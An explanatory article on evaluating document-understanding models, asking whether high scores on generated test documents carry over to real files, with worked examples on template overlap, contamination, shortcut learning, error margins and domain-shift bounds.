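# Do high scores on synthetic document benchmarks show that a model will work on real documents?

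## Generated test sets, real documents and the difference between them

A document model is a program that takes a page or a file and returns text, a category, extracted fields or an answer. Many developers train such models on generated (or synthetic) documents. A program or a language model makes these pages and puts the correct answers in them, so the developer knows what the answers are. Developers often test the model on more pages from the same source, but users want to run it on real documents from their own mail and files.

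Suppose a supplier sells a model that finds the renewal date in a contract. The supplier trained it on contracts generated by a program, then tested it on 2,000 more from the same program, and it gave the right date for 1,940 of them, or 97%. A buyer asks whether the model will work on the contracts in her firm's files. Those are her target documents, meaning the real documents she plans to use the model on, in the proportions in which they arrive. Some follow the firm's standard form, others came from the other side's lawyers, and many exist only as scans of a signed copy.

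Finding a renewal date is an extraction task. Document models also transcribe pages, sort them into categories such as invoice or letter, and answer questions about them. These tasks often depend on one another. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues point out in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) that an extraction system working only from a page's transcription cannot correct mistakes in it, so if the transcription puts a figure under the wrong column heading, the system's answer will be wrong.

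### How a generator makes a page

The generator is the whole process that makes these documents: content, templates, rendering, simulated damage and answers. According to *Beyond Human Annotation* (2026), a survey of the methods, a template usually fixes the structure first, then a program fills in the content, and a rendering engine turns the result into a page. For the contract model, the program might pick two company names and the date 1 March 2027, drop them into a fixed renewal clause, typeset the contract as a PDF and store "1 March 2027" as the answer.

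OCRia-1, the model that Rangapur and colleagues built, transcribes page images into text with marks for headings, tables and formatting. Its page generator takes a finished transcription and renders it as a PDF page, using styles and templates sampled from real documents. The correct transcription is therefore known without anyone having to read the page. Of the 100,979 training pages, 82,943 are real and 18,036 are generated. Most of the generated pages (13,953) focus on tables and charts, while 3,189 cover forms and formatting and 894 are variants of plain text.

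Some generators use a language model to write the text. *Synth-JDoc* (Sasagawa, Kurita and Kawahara, 2026) uses Japanese text that a language model wrote around nouns from a dictionary. It places the text in web-page templates with one to four columns, set horizontally or vertically in one of 49 fonts, and a browser renders the pages. *DocDjinn* (Lamott, Saifullah and colleagues, 2026) starts from real pages. It shows a few to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and asks for new documents of the same kind together with the answers. Other software then adds handwriting, stamps and logos. Because the answers come from a model, the pipeline has to check them. For instance, it discards a page if an extracted value does not appear in the page's text.

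A freshly rendered page is cleaner than most paper. Rangapur and colleagues describe no step that simulates a scanner, but Sasagawa and colleagues add noise to imitate the texture of paper, tilt and distort the page as if it had been badly placed, and add shadows and blur. For harsher damage they use Augraphy, a software library that simulates bleeding ink, stains, scribbles and folds. Their final mixture is 40% clean pages, 30% scan-like pages and 30% pages with Augraphy damage. The generator in *WeVisDoc* (2026) also applies damage in the order it would happen. For a photograph of a photocopy, it adds the effects of paper and ink first, then those of the copier, then those of the camera.

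The stored answer for a generated page has to match the text on that page. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, which is to derive both the page image and the correct transcription from one HTML file, so that the two agree by construction. That guarantee is lost when an image-generating model draws the page directly. Sasagawa and colleagues asked one to draw pages containing the same text as their own pages, and it often distorted characters, so the stored answer no longer matched the page.

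### Why developers generate documents

The best reason to generate test documents is that their correct answers can be known exactly. A person has to read a real contract to record its renewal date, and if that person misreads it, every later check compares the model with a wrong answer. Ahuja (2026) makes this argument in *The Checking Problem*, a study of language models on financial paperwork. For four of his six tasks, he wrote a script that picks the values first, builds the document around them and saves them as the answer key, without using a language model. One key still wrongly classed a client as meeting size thresholds that the client's figures missed. Two models lost marks for the right answer, and a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same mistake. Generating documents therefore prevents reading errors in the key, but the key can still be wrong if the rule that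 produces it is wrong.

Privacy is another reason to use generated documents, since real files often contain personal information. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a widely used public collection of 400,000 scanned pages and found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of them, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Rangapur and colleagues used generated pages to cover difficult cases without putting customers' documents into the training data.

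The same team generated long tables because real collections contain few of them and people find them hard to transcribe accurately. A supplier of contract software could likewise generate a thousand contracts with an unusual renewal clause that might appear only twice in a real archive. Lamott and colleagues describe good labels for varied document types as expensive and slow to obtain, whereas a generator produces labels along with the pages.

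None of these reasons depends on the generated pages being a representative sample of anyone's files. Over-producing rare clauses may make a generator excellent for training, but its pages would still be unrepresentative of the buyer's contracts.

### Training data, test data and distribution

Before training, a developer normally splits a collection into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which the developer uses only to measure the result. Developers often use a third part, the validation set, to choose settings. The split prevents the most basic kind of misleading score, in which a model does well by remembering the items it learned from.

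Holding out test items does not change where they came from. If a developer splits one pile of documents at random, both parts come from the same process and have the same mix of layouts, phrasings and scanning quality. Statisticians call that process, together with how often it produces each kind of item, a distribution. An in-distribution test uses held-out items from the same process as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses items from a different process, such as another archive, another set of layouts or another way of capturing the page. *Do-GOOD* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) observed that most document datasets followed the in-distribution design.

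The supplier's 2,000 contracts are an in-distribution test, but the buyer's files are out-of-distribution for this model. How far out depends on how they differ from the generator's output.

### Four ways in which real documents differ

He et al. divide the possible changes into text, layout and image changes. A change in what counts as correct needs a separate category.

For a contract, the first differences to consider are in wording and content. The supplier's generator may have a few dozen renewal clauses, all of which state a date. A real contract may say that it continues for successive twelve-month periods unless one party gives ninety days' notice, so the reader has to work out the date from the start date on another page. An amendment may also have changed the date. Ahuja notes that his generated documents lack the inconsistent drafting between sections that real ones have. Some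 files in the contracts folder will also not be contracts. Larson and Leach treat this as a separate problem, which they call semantic shift, where a document belongs to none of the model's categories and should be set aside.

A document's layout can change while its words stay the same. A renewal date, for example, may appear in a numbered clause, in a box on the cover sheet or in a schedule at the back. He et al. isolate layout changes by altering only the position of text. They merge neighbouring text boxes into larger ones or move a piece of text elsewhere on the page.

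Capture is how the page became a file. The same contract can be a PDF exported from a word processor, a scan of the signed copy or a phone photograph of that copy. How much capture matters depends partly on the model's inputs. In one experiment, He and colleagues blanked out half, then three quarters, then all of the page image given to LayoutLMv3, which also receives the words and their positions as separate input. Its score for labelling items of text barely changed. But the words on a scanned page come from text-recognition software, so a bad scan still corrupts the text the model receives.

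The test set and the buyer may also define the correct answer differently. The supplier's answer key might record the day the new term begins, while the buyer's lawyers use the last day for giving notice. The model could then get every contract right by one convention and wrong by the other. Transcription has the same problem. On a public test of mathematical pages, OCRia-1 failed 440 formula checks, but Rangapur and colleagues report that in 143 of them its output produced the same printed formula as the reference, in a different notation. Counting those as correct raises its score in that category from 85.0 to 89.9 on the same documents.

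Together, such differences can greatly reduce accuracy. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on drawings of chemical structures, an average of 94.0% were correct on generated images and 23.1% on images from real documents.

### "Synthetic" and "in-distribution" are separate properties

The term "synthetic" describes how a page was made. "In-distribution" compares a test with a particular model's training data, so the same test can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. The two are easy to confuse because the most common kind of generated test is also in-distribution.

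A generated test can therefore come from a generator that was not used in training. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 newly generated pages, including legal contracts. Its makers tested 58 models on it, most of them from other developers. Each page has a clean version, a version with simulated damage and a version captured through a real camera or screen, which separates the effect of capture from the other three differences. Real test pages can also come from the same archive as the training pages, as in RVL-CDIP, the collection that Larson and Leach audited.

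| | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| **Generated pages** | The supplier's 2,000 contracts, from the generator that made the training contracts | PureDocBench, for a model whose developer trained on other material |
| **Real pages** | The 40,000 test pages of RVL-CDIP, for a model trained on its 320,000 training pages | The buyer's own contracts; also RVL-CDIP-N, 1,002 pages that Larson and Leach use, in the same categories but from other sources |

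The boundary between the columns is not sharp. OvisOCR2, one of the 58 models in the PureDocBench comparison, was also trained on pages that a browser rendered from HTML, so PureDocBench's generator is new to it but perhaps not very different from what it trained on. Real test pages can also resemble the training data. When Guan and colleagues added real drawings to their training data, they removed every molecule that also appeared in the tests, but they warn that similarities in drawing style and source remain. They treat figures from chemistry journals as their clearest test on unfamiliar material, because the patent and hand-drawn test sets are closer to the training data.

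A buyer who is told that a model was tested on real documents also needs to know whose documents they were and whether the training pages came from the same source.

### The metrics

A few measures recur in this literature, and they can give quite different verdicts on one output.

- Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right: 1,940 out of 2,000, or 97%.
- Exact match gives an extracted value full credit if it equals the stored answer and none otherwise. Scorers usually tidy both sides beforehand; Ahuja, for example, first puts currency amounts and percentages into a standard format.
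- F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true answers that it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
- Edit-distance similarity starts from the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the reference. A common version divides that number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1.

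F1 is useful when some documents contain no answer. Suppose 80 of 100 contracts have a renewal date, and the model returns 90 dates, 72 of them correct. Precision is 0.80 (72/90), recall is 0.90 (72/80), and F1 is about 0.85. The 18 dates that the model made up or got wrong lower the precision.

Edit distance suits long transcriptions, where one wrong letter should not make the whole page count as wrong. The character error rate is similar, but it divides by the length of the reference alone and can exceed 100%. In the tests by Sasagawa and colleagues, one model reached 154% before further training, partly because it kept repeating the same string. For a single date, edit distance gives far too high a score. If the contract renews on 1 March 2027 and the model returns "1 March 2021", the firm records the wrong year, but only one character in twelve is wrong. The edit-distance similarity is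 about 92%, while the exact-match score is zero.

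## Tracing what the test set shares with the training data

The buyer first needs to find out how the supplier made the 2,000 test contracts and what they have in common with the training contracts. She already knows that one program made both. The test contracts might be almost copies of training contracts, or the supplier might have kept some layouts and renewal clauses out of training and tested only on those, which would make 97% much stronger evidence.

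### Levels of overlap

The table below lists kinds of overlap between the test set and the training data, from closest to most distant. One test set can have several kinds. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so a new seed makes the same generator produce different documents. A seed corpus is the collection of real pages or text that a generator starts from.

| Test and training share | What a model can exploit | What a good score can still show | What to ask the makers |
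|---|---|---|---|
| The same documents, or near-duplicates | Answers it remembers | Little beyond memory | How did you search for copies, and how many did you remove? |
| The same templates, with new values | The usual position of each value and the words around it | That it reads new values on known forms | How many templates appear only in the test? |
| The same generator, with a new random seed | The program's fixed choices, such as its date range, fonts and list of clauses | That it handles more output from this program | What did you change for the test besides the seed? |
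| The same seed corpus or archive | Recurring companies, phrases and scanner marks | That it handles other documents from this collection | Can you trace each test item to its source, and did you split the sources before generating? |
| The same language model as writer or labeller | That model's habits of phrasing and its mistakes | That it agrees with the language model on new material | Which model wrote the text, which wrote the answers, and who checked them? |
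| Nothing known: an independent source | Only what the two sources have in common by chance | That it transfers to this other source | Who collected the test, and did anyone use it to adjust the model? |

Whether a shared template is a fault depends on the task. Larson and Leach count two purchase orders on the same form as duplicates because their models only have to name the type of document, which the form alone reveals. An extraction model still has to read the new values. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time-series data, also bases the choice of split on the task. A test of whether a model can classify new subjects must keep each subject's recordings on one side of the split, while a test of whether it can re-identify known subjects needs new recordings of subjects in the training data.

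Similarly, if the supplier trained the model on the buyer's own standard form, new contracts on that form are a fair test of how it will handle that part of her files, but not of how it will handle drafts from the other side's lawyers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting scores on known and unseen templates separately, which would give her a score for each kind of contract.

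Overlap through a seed corpus is easy to miss because the pages look new. *Generating Synthetic Invoices via Layout-Preserving Content Replacement* (2025) shows several invoices made from one real invoice, all with its layout but with new names, addresses and items. A random split could put some of them in training and others in the test. *Open Annotations and Synthetic Data for Field Localisation in Indian Bank Cheques* (2026) traced each generated cheque to its source by matching the field coordinates, which had carried over from the real cheque. The developers removed 41 generated cheques whose source was in the real validation or test data, which left 194 for training. The training and test cheques still shared each bank's printed design. The developers argue correctly that this cannot leak the contents of the test cheques, but the test covers only bank designs that the model has seen.

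A test written by a language model can also favour that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 passages per language pair for translation into English. All three models translated every passage, and the model that had written the passages marked the translations. Each model ranked itself first. When an independent scoring program marked the translations instead, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. GPT-4.1 kept most of its advantage, which suggests that it came mainly from writing the passages, while Claude's had come mainly from the marking.

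These were translations from languages with little written text, such as Bemba and Aymara, and the researchers found the models' phrasing less distinctive in widely used languages. The effect on English contracts may therefore be small. Labels are a separate risk. *Silencer* (2025) extends the study of this bias to tests in which a language model also supplies the answers counted as correct. A document model can then get full marks for repeating the labelling model's mistakes, as with the error in Ahuja's answer key, and it is more likely to repeat them if it was trained on that model's labels.

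An independent test set can lose its independence later. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* warns that once a developer adapts a system with samples from the test institution, those samples no longer test generalisation. A good disclosure specifies how the test data differ from the training data. For example, *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) states that the tests for its fine-tuned model come from different workflows than the training data, with different document classes, layouts, issuing authorities and lists of fields. Outsiders cannot verify this because the benchmarks are internal. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* found that 41 of the archive's 128 test sets were not independent of their training sets, and that 65 datasets lacked the information needed to check for shared sources.

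### Finding copies

These checks need the training data, so usually the supplier has to run them and the buyer has to ask for the results.

Exact copies are the easiest to find because identical files have the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. A program can look for hashes that appear in both the training data and the test set. But a second scan of the same contract produces a different file with a different hash, so the supplier should also extract the text, remove differences in spacing and capitals, and hash the result.

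To find near-duplicates, a program splits each text into overlapping runs of a few words, then divides the number of runs two documents share by the number of different runs in the two together. For example, the clause "This agreement renews on 1 March 2027 unless either party gives notice" has twelve words, which make ten runs of three. If another contract has the same clause with the date 9 June 2028, the two clauses share five of fifteen different runs, an overlap of 33%. At a common cut-off of 80%, the program would not flag this pair. Whole contracts on one template would score much higher because they share pages of fixed wording, but receipts might not, because they consist largely of changing values. Comparing every pair is slow, so developers often use MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers from which a program can estimate the overlap.

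Generated documents allow a better check because the supplier can identify the words the generator filled in and replace each value with a placeholder before comparing. Two clauses that differ only in their dates then both have "[date]" in the same place and match exactly.

None of this catches a text that has the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that posed the same problem as a test item in another form. When they ran the standard text-matching checks on the confirmed pairs, no single check removed more than 6.5% of them. The tests were programming problems, but a generator that asks a language model to rephrase its contracts creates the same difficulty.

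The supplier should also report how many distinct renewal clauses the test contains, as well as how many contracts, because many contracts can share the same clause. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) describes his attempt to build a classifier that judges how urgently a patient needs care from a message in Kinyarwanda. His generator surrounded a sentence written by a person with different greetings, time expressions and closing lines, which could turn one sentence into 446 rows of data. The record for one of his test splits showed that every test row was built on a phrase that also appeared in training, but nobody noticed because the two fields people read were both zero. His evaluation set of 17,942 rows came from just nine sentences, and he argues that it cannot support any verdict on a model.

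### Grouping pages by layout

If the generator saved a template name with each page, the supplier can easily group the pages by that name. Otherwise, the supplier can turn each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its text, layout and appearance, and use a clustering program to group pages with similar embeddings. Someone should then look at a few pages from every group, and at pairs near the boundary between groups, to check that the groups match the templates. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) tests this approach on 10,000 generated invoices from 50 known templates, and on versions with added noise, shadows, folds and ink marks.

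Simple rules can also identify documents that share a template. In *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) examined SROIE, a set of 1,000 scanned receipts, and FUNSD, a set of 199 scanned forms. They grouped the receipts by business, because receipts from one business share a layout as well as a name and address. For forms, they counted the printed questions that two forms had in common and divided by the number of questions on the longer form. Two forms with ten and eight questions, seven of them shared, would score 0.7. They used 0.7 as the threshold for treating two forms as one template, and chose it by comparing the results with groups they had made by hand.

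### Splitting by template

Once the groups are known, the supplier can put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Suppose he has 30 contracts, five on each of six templates, and sets aside ten for testing.

| Template | Random split: training / test | Split by template: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
| B | 3 / 2 | 5 / 0 |
| C | 3 / 2 | 0 / 5 |
| D | 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
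| E | 2 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| F | 4 / 1 | 0 / 5 |

In the random split, every template in the test also appears in training, so a model could get all ten contracts right by recognising the template and copying the date from its usual place. In the split by template, no test contract uses a layout from training, so a model that learned only the usual places cannot use them to find the date in templates C and F. A larger collection would still have this problem under a random split. If each template had 100 contracts, a template would stay out of training only if all 100 were randomly assigned to the test.

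The supplier has to decide what counts as a template. If his program chooses the layout and the renewal clause separately, holding out two layouts still leaves every clause in training, so he should hold out some clauses as well. He then has to retrain the model before scoring it on C and F, because the existing model has already seen them. If retraining costs too much, he can write new templates and test the existing model on those.

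Holding out whole templates can leave very few to test on. In *FormStruct-Bench*, Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 forms from each of 70 templates and assigned 49 templates to training, 10 to validation and 11 to the test. That gives 1,100 test pages, but each template accounts for 9% of them. Government and immigration forms make up 27% of the training templates, and the test contains none. Training forms have between one and eight regions, while test forms have only four to six. Ban and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the kinds of form in the test. All 70 templates also went through the same rendering process, so the training and test sets still share a generator even though they don't share layouts.

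### How much scores fell without the overlap

Laatiri and colleagues measured the effect of shared templates on models that are now several years old. In the official SROIE split, 75% of test receipts used a template that also appeared in training. In FUNSD, 8 of 50 test forms (16%) did. The researchers made new splits in which no template appeared in both training and test, then trained 14 versions of eight models on both the old and new splits, four times each with different validation data. On SROIE, the average F1 fell from 94.34 with the old split to 85.60 with the new one.

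Models that used only the text lost 10.5 points on average, against 7.5 for models that also used layout or images. On FUNSD the losses were 3.5 and 0.5 points respectively, which is unsurprising because so few test forms had a match. The ranking also changed. LiLT, which uses text and layout, rose from fourth on the original SROIE test set to first on the new one. The new test sets contain different documents, so some of the drop could come from harder receipts. But two of the four values to extract were the business's name and address, which a model could have memorized if it had seen the same business in training.

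A new template lowers a model's score less when the model has trained on many others. *VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared tests on known and unseen templates, using 200 training documents each time. Its registration forms came in only three templates, and when models trained on two and were tested on the third, F1 fell by 13 to 27 points. Its forms for buying political advertising came in many templates, and F1 fell by less than one point. Overall scores on the advertising forms were below 50, mainly because the models could not extract the tables of individual advertisements. Such low scores could have hidden a larger drop, but when every field counted equally, scores were around 85 and the drop was still at most about 1.5 points. A contract supplier who trains on many layouts may therefore lose little on a new one, though only a test with held-out templates would show it.

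Newer general-purpose language models depend less on having seen the template. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) cites an older classifier that reached 91.86% precision on six invoice templates it had trained on and 67.20% on a seventh. Gemini and Mistral models, given a few examples from one family of templates, reached 95.24% and 91.50% on templates with a different structure. The unseen templates differed between the two tests, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly. The Gemini and Mistral models also had not been trained on thousands of invoices from the same templates. Fine-tuning a general model on documents from a single generator can make it depend on familiar templates again.

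### When the input gives away the answer

A test can reveal its answers even if it shares no documents with the training data. In *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this problem in FUNSD. LayoutLMv3 and similar models receive word positions as the coordinates of boxes around pieces of text, normally one box per line.

In FUNSD, the annotators drew a box around each block of text and labelled the block as, for example, a question or an answer. The usual test gives the model each block's box as layout information, but the model must also predict the block's boundaries. All the words in an answer have the same coordinates, so the model can find where the answer starts and ends from changes in the coordinates alone. Splitting FUNSD differently would not fix this, because the training and test forms have the same flaw.

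Zhang and colleagues revised the annotations on the same 199 forms so that the boxes follow lines of text and no longer match the answers, but left the items to find almost unchanged. They trained three models on each version, and F1 for finding and labelling items was 7.5 to 8.6 points lower on the revised one. LayoutLMv3-base, for example, fell from 90.85 to 82.30. GeoLayoutLM also lost its image input in the revised version, which may also have contributed to its drop.

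The researchers then tested LayoutLMv3-base, trained on the original forms, with only a box for each word. Its score fell from 90.85 to 22.75. When they used word boxes in training as well as testing, the model scored 81.06, so the page contained enough information to do most of the task properly. The unfamiliar input explains part of the drop, because the score of the model trained on the revised forms also fell, from 82.30 to 50.53. Zhang and colleagues identify the same annotation style in CORD, a set of receipts, and note that many of its receipts have identical contents, but they measured the change in scores only on FUNSD.

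The contract supplier could easily make this mistake. His program has the exact position of each clause it placed, and if the test passes those positions to the model, the model gets information that the buyer's scans will not include. She should ask what the model received along with each test page, and whether the same information will exist for her files.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described the general problem before today's document models existed. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under other conditions. In its simplest example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so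 it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes were in different positions.

The in-distribution test could not have revealed this, and more pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because a rule based on position and a rule based on shape give the same answers on all of them. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal marker on the image. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate and performed surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals.

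A generator can create a shortcut by leaving something constant. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned models on 2,998 generated cheques and tested them on 750 more with different payees, amounts, dates and background images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored an F1 of 0.983 on the test set. On 400 cheques from another program, with Indian banks and a different date format, it scored 0.593 and gave the date as 06/05/2024 every time.

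Every training cheque was from 2024. The test cheques came from the same table of values, so a model that always answered 2024 would have lost little or nothing. The constant year does not explain why the day and month were always the same too, but the original test did not reveal either fault. SmolVLM2-2.2B scored lower than the other model on the original test (0.906) but higher on the unfamiliar cheques (0.788), so a buyer choosing by the original score would have picked the worse model for those cheques.

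Later work has shown that training can raise scores on unseen items from one benchmark without much general improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there. Training on similar items that were not duplicates barely helped. Removing every copied item from the training set may therefore not be enough for a generated test if items written to the same pattern remain.

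### Underspecification

Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Changing something as arbitrary as the random seed can then change how the model behaves on data from other sources. If the training data instead lead every model to learn the same shortcut, retraining should reproduce the same failure.

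Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures. The researchers found a similar pattern in ten models built to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Those models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

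Larger models may vary less from one training seed to another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained with different seeds. The larger models moved back towards agreement late in training, while the smallest never did. The comparison covered predictions on ordinary text, and models that agree there may still treat a bad scan differently after fine-tuning.

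Underspecification matters to the buyer even after she has chosen a model. If the supplier retrains it and reports 97% again, the new version may handle her scans differently, so she should repeat any test on her own contracts before switching to it.

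## What a score on generated documents supports

The supplier's 97% directly supports the conclusion that the model would find the right renewal date in about 97% of a much larger set of contracts generated by the same program. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of test contracts and how much they resemble one another. Whether the estimate also holds for the buyer's files depends on how those files differ from the program's output, which the test did not measure.

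### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For most tests that population is hypothetical, but the contract supplier can produce more of his by running the program again. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to the next. For answers that are either right or wrong:

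standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of items)

With a score of 0.97 on 2,000 contracts, the standard error is 0.0038. About 95% of samples produce a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the 95% margin is about 0.75 percentage points. The model's accuracy on the program's output is probably between 96.25% and 97.75%.

The formula assumes that the contracts are independent. Suppose instead that the test has 100 contracts on each of 20 templates, and that the model gets everything right on 18 templates but only 70% right on the other two. The overall score is still 97%, but all 60 mistakes come from two templates. Another set of 20 might include no difficult templates, or five.

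The intra-template correlation measures this clustering. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between templates rather than within them. It is 0 if the model is equally accurate on every template, and 1 if it gets either all or none of the contracts on each template right. In this example it is about 0.28. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* applies the same measure to medical trials, where patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.3:

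design effect = 1 + (contracts per template − 1) × correlation = 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the score's variance (the square of its standard error). Dividing 2,000 by the design effect of 30.7 gives an effective sample size of about 65, so the test is only as precise as one with 65 independent contracts. The margin grows to about 4 points.

Adding contracts on the same 20 templates would hardly help. Even 20,000 contracts would raise the effective sample only from 65 to 67. If the supplier instead spread 2,000 contracts over 200 templates, the effective sample would be about 540 and the margin of error would be 1.4 points.

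Clustering also matters in established tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations. They require the result for each item, not just the overall score.

A margin of 4 points around 97% also extends past 100%, which shows that the formula is unreliable for a sample this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 independent questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which cannot go past 100%. With an effective sample of 65, it runs from about 90% to 99%. That range is still approximate, and for clustered questions they prefer a Bayesian model that allows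 accuracy to differ between groups.

The correct margin of error depends on the claim. If the program has only these 20 templates, all its further output will use them, and the margin of 0.75 points is correct. The wider margin applies to a claim about new templates from the same program. That claim also requires that the supplier kept the 20 test templates out of training. Otherwise, accuracy on new templates may be lower than 97%, and no margin of error accounts for that difference.

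### When the mix of documents changes

The buyer's files may contain the same kinds of contract as the generated test documents, but in different proportions. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of documents changes but the right answer for each document stays the same. The density ratio for a kind of document is its share of the buyer's files divided by its share of the test documents.

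| Renewal clause | Share of generated contracts | Share of buyer's contracts | Density ratio | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the date | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 99% |
| Requires the reader to work out the date | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 89% |

The model scores 97% on the generated mix (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 89%) but would score 92% on the buyer's mix. The supplier can calculate this from the existing test by weighting each result by the density ratio, so that a contract with a harder clause counts 3.5 times. This estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on 400 of the 2,000 contracts. Even if those contracts are independent, the margin of error is about 2.2 points.

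The largest density ratio also limits how much higher the error rate can be on the buyer's files than on the test. No kind of contract is more than 3.5 times as common in her files as in the test, so if the error rate on the test is 3%, it is at most 10.5% on her files.

Both calculations assume that the model is equally accurate on generated and real contracts of the same kind. They fail if the buyer has a kind of contract that the generator never produces, because the density ratio then requires dividing by zero and there are no test results to reweight. They also don't apply if the buyer and the supplier count different dates as correct, because the right answers then differ as well as the mix of contracts.

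### A bound on the error on real documents

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit that allows for both kinds of change. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a contract renews automatically. The source is where the training data come from (here, the generator), and the target is where people will use the model. Apart from an allowance for sampling error:

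target error ≤ source error + distance between the distributions + best joint error

The source error is the model's error rate on generated contracts, for example 3%.

Two models of the same type, such as two versions of the supplier's network with different weights, may disagree at different rates on generated and real contracts. The distance is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. If one pair disagrees on 2% of generated contracts and 30% of real ones, the distance is at least 28 points. If the distance is large, the supplier's model could agree with a good model on nearly all generated contracts and still disagree with it on many real ones.

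The best joint error is the lowest total of source error and target error that a single model of this type can achieve. If that model has 1% error on generated contracts and 4% on real ones, the best joint error is 5%. It will be large if the same contract needs different answers in the supplier's test and the buyer's office. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that training on the source may therefore fail even if the distance between source and target is zero.

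If the distance is exactly 28 points, the error bound in this example is 3 + 28 + 5 = 36%. The model could do much better, but the bound guarantees only that it gets at least 64% of the buyer's contracts right.

A test on generated documents measures only the source error. Estimating the distance requires real documents, which can be unlabeled, and estimating the best joint error requires labeled ones. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labeled real documents to estimate the joint error accurately would not need to adapt a model from another source.

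The bound is also too loose to give useful figures for most models. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on simple models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With 5,000 reviews from each of two product types, the allowance for sampling error alone is almost 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They therefore compared sources using an approximate measure of distance. The further a product type was from clothing by this measure, the more mistakes models trained on its reviews made on clothing reviews.

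### When the generator misses some real documents

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, examined what can happen when a generator cannot produce some of the real data. They also studied yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the same rule determines the right answers for generated and real items. Their results depend on how much of the real data the generator covers.

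Suppose the generated data covers every kind of real document, and the density ratio (how much more common a document is in real data than in generated data) is never too large. Then, as the generated training set grows, the model's error on real data approaches the lowest error that this type of model can reach. It does so at the same rate as with real training data, apart from a constant factor. If the ratio has no upper limit but is moderate on average, the guarantee is weaker.

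Odunlami and colleagues illustrated this with points on a plane, where the generated points filled a disk and the real ones lay in a ring inside it. Small networks trained on either kind improved at similar rates. With few training points, however, results from generated data varied more, because few of those points might fall in the ring. The researchers recommend generating many more training items than one would need of real ones, and accept that users can almost never verify complete coverage.

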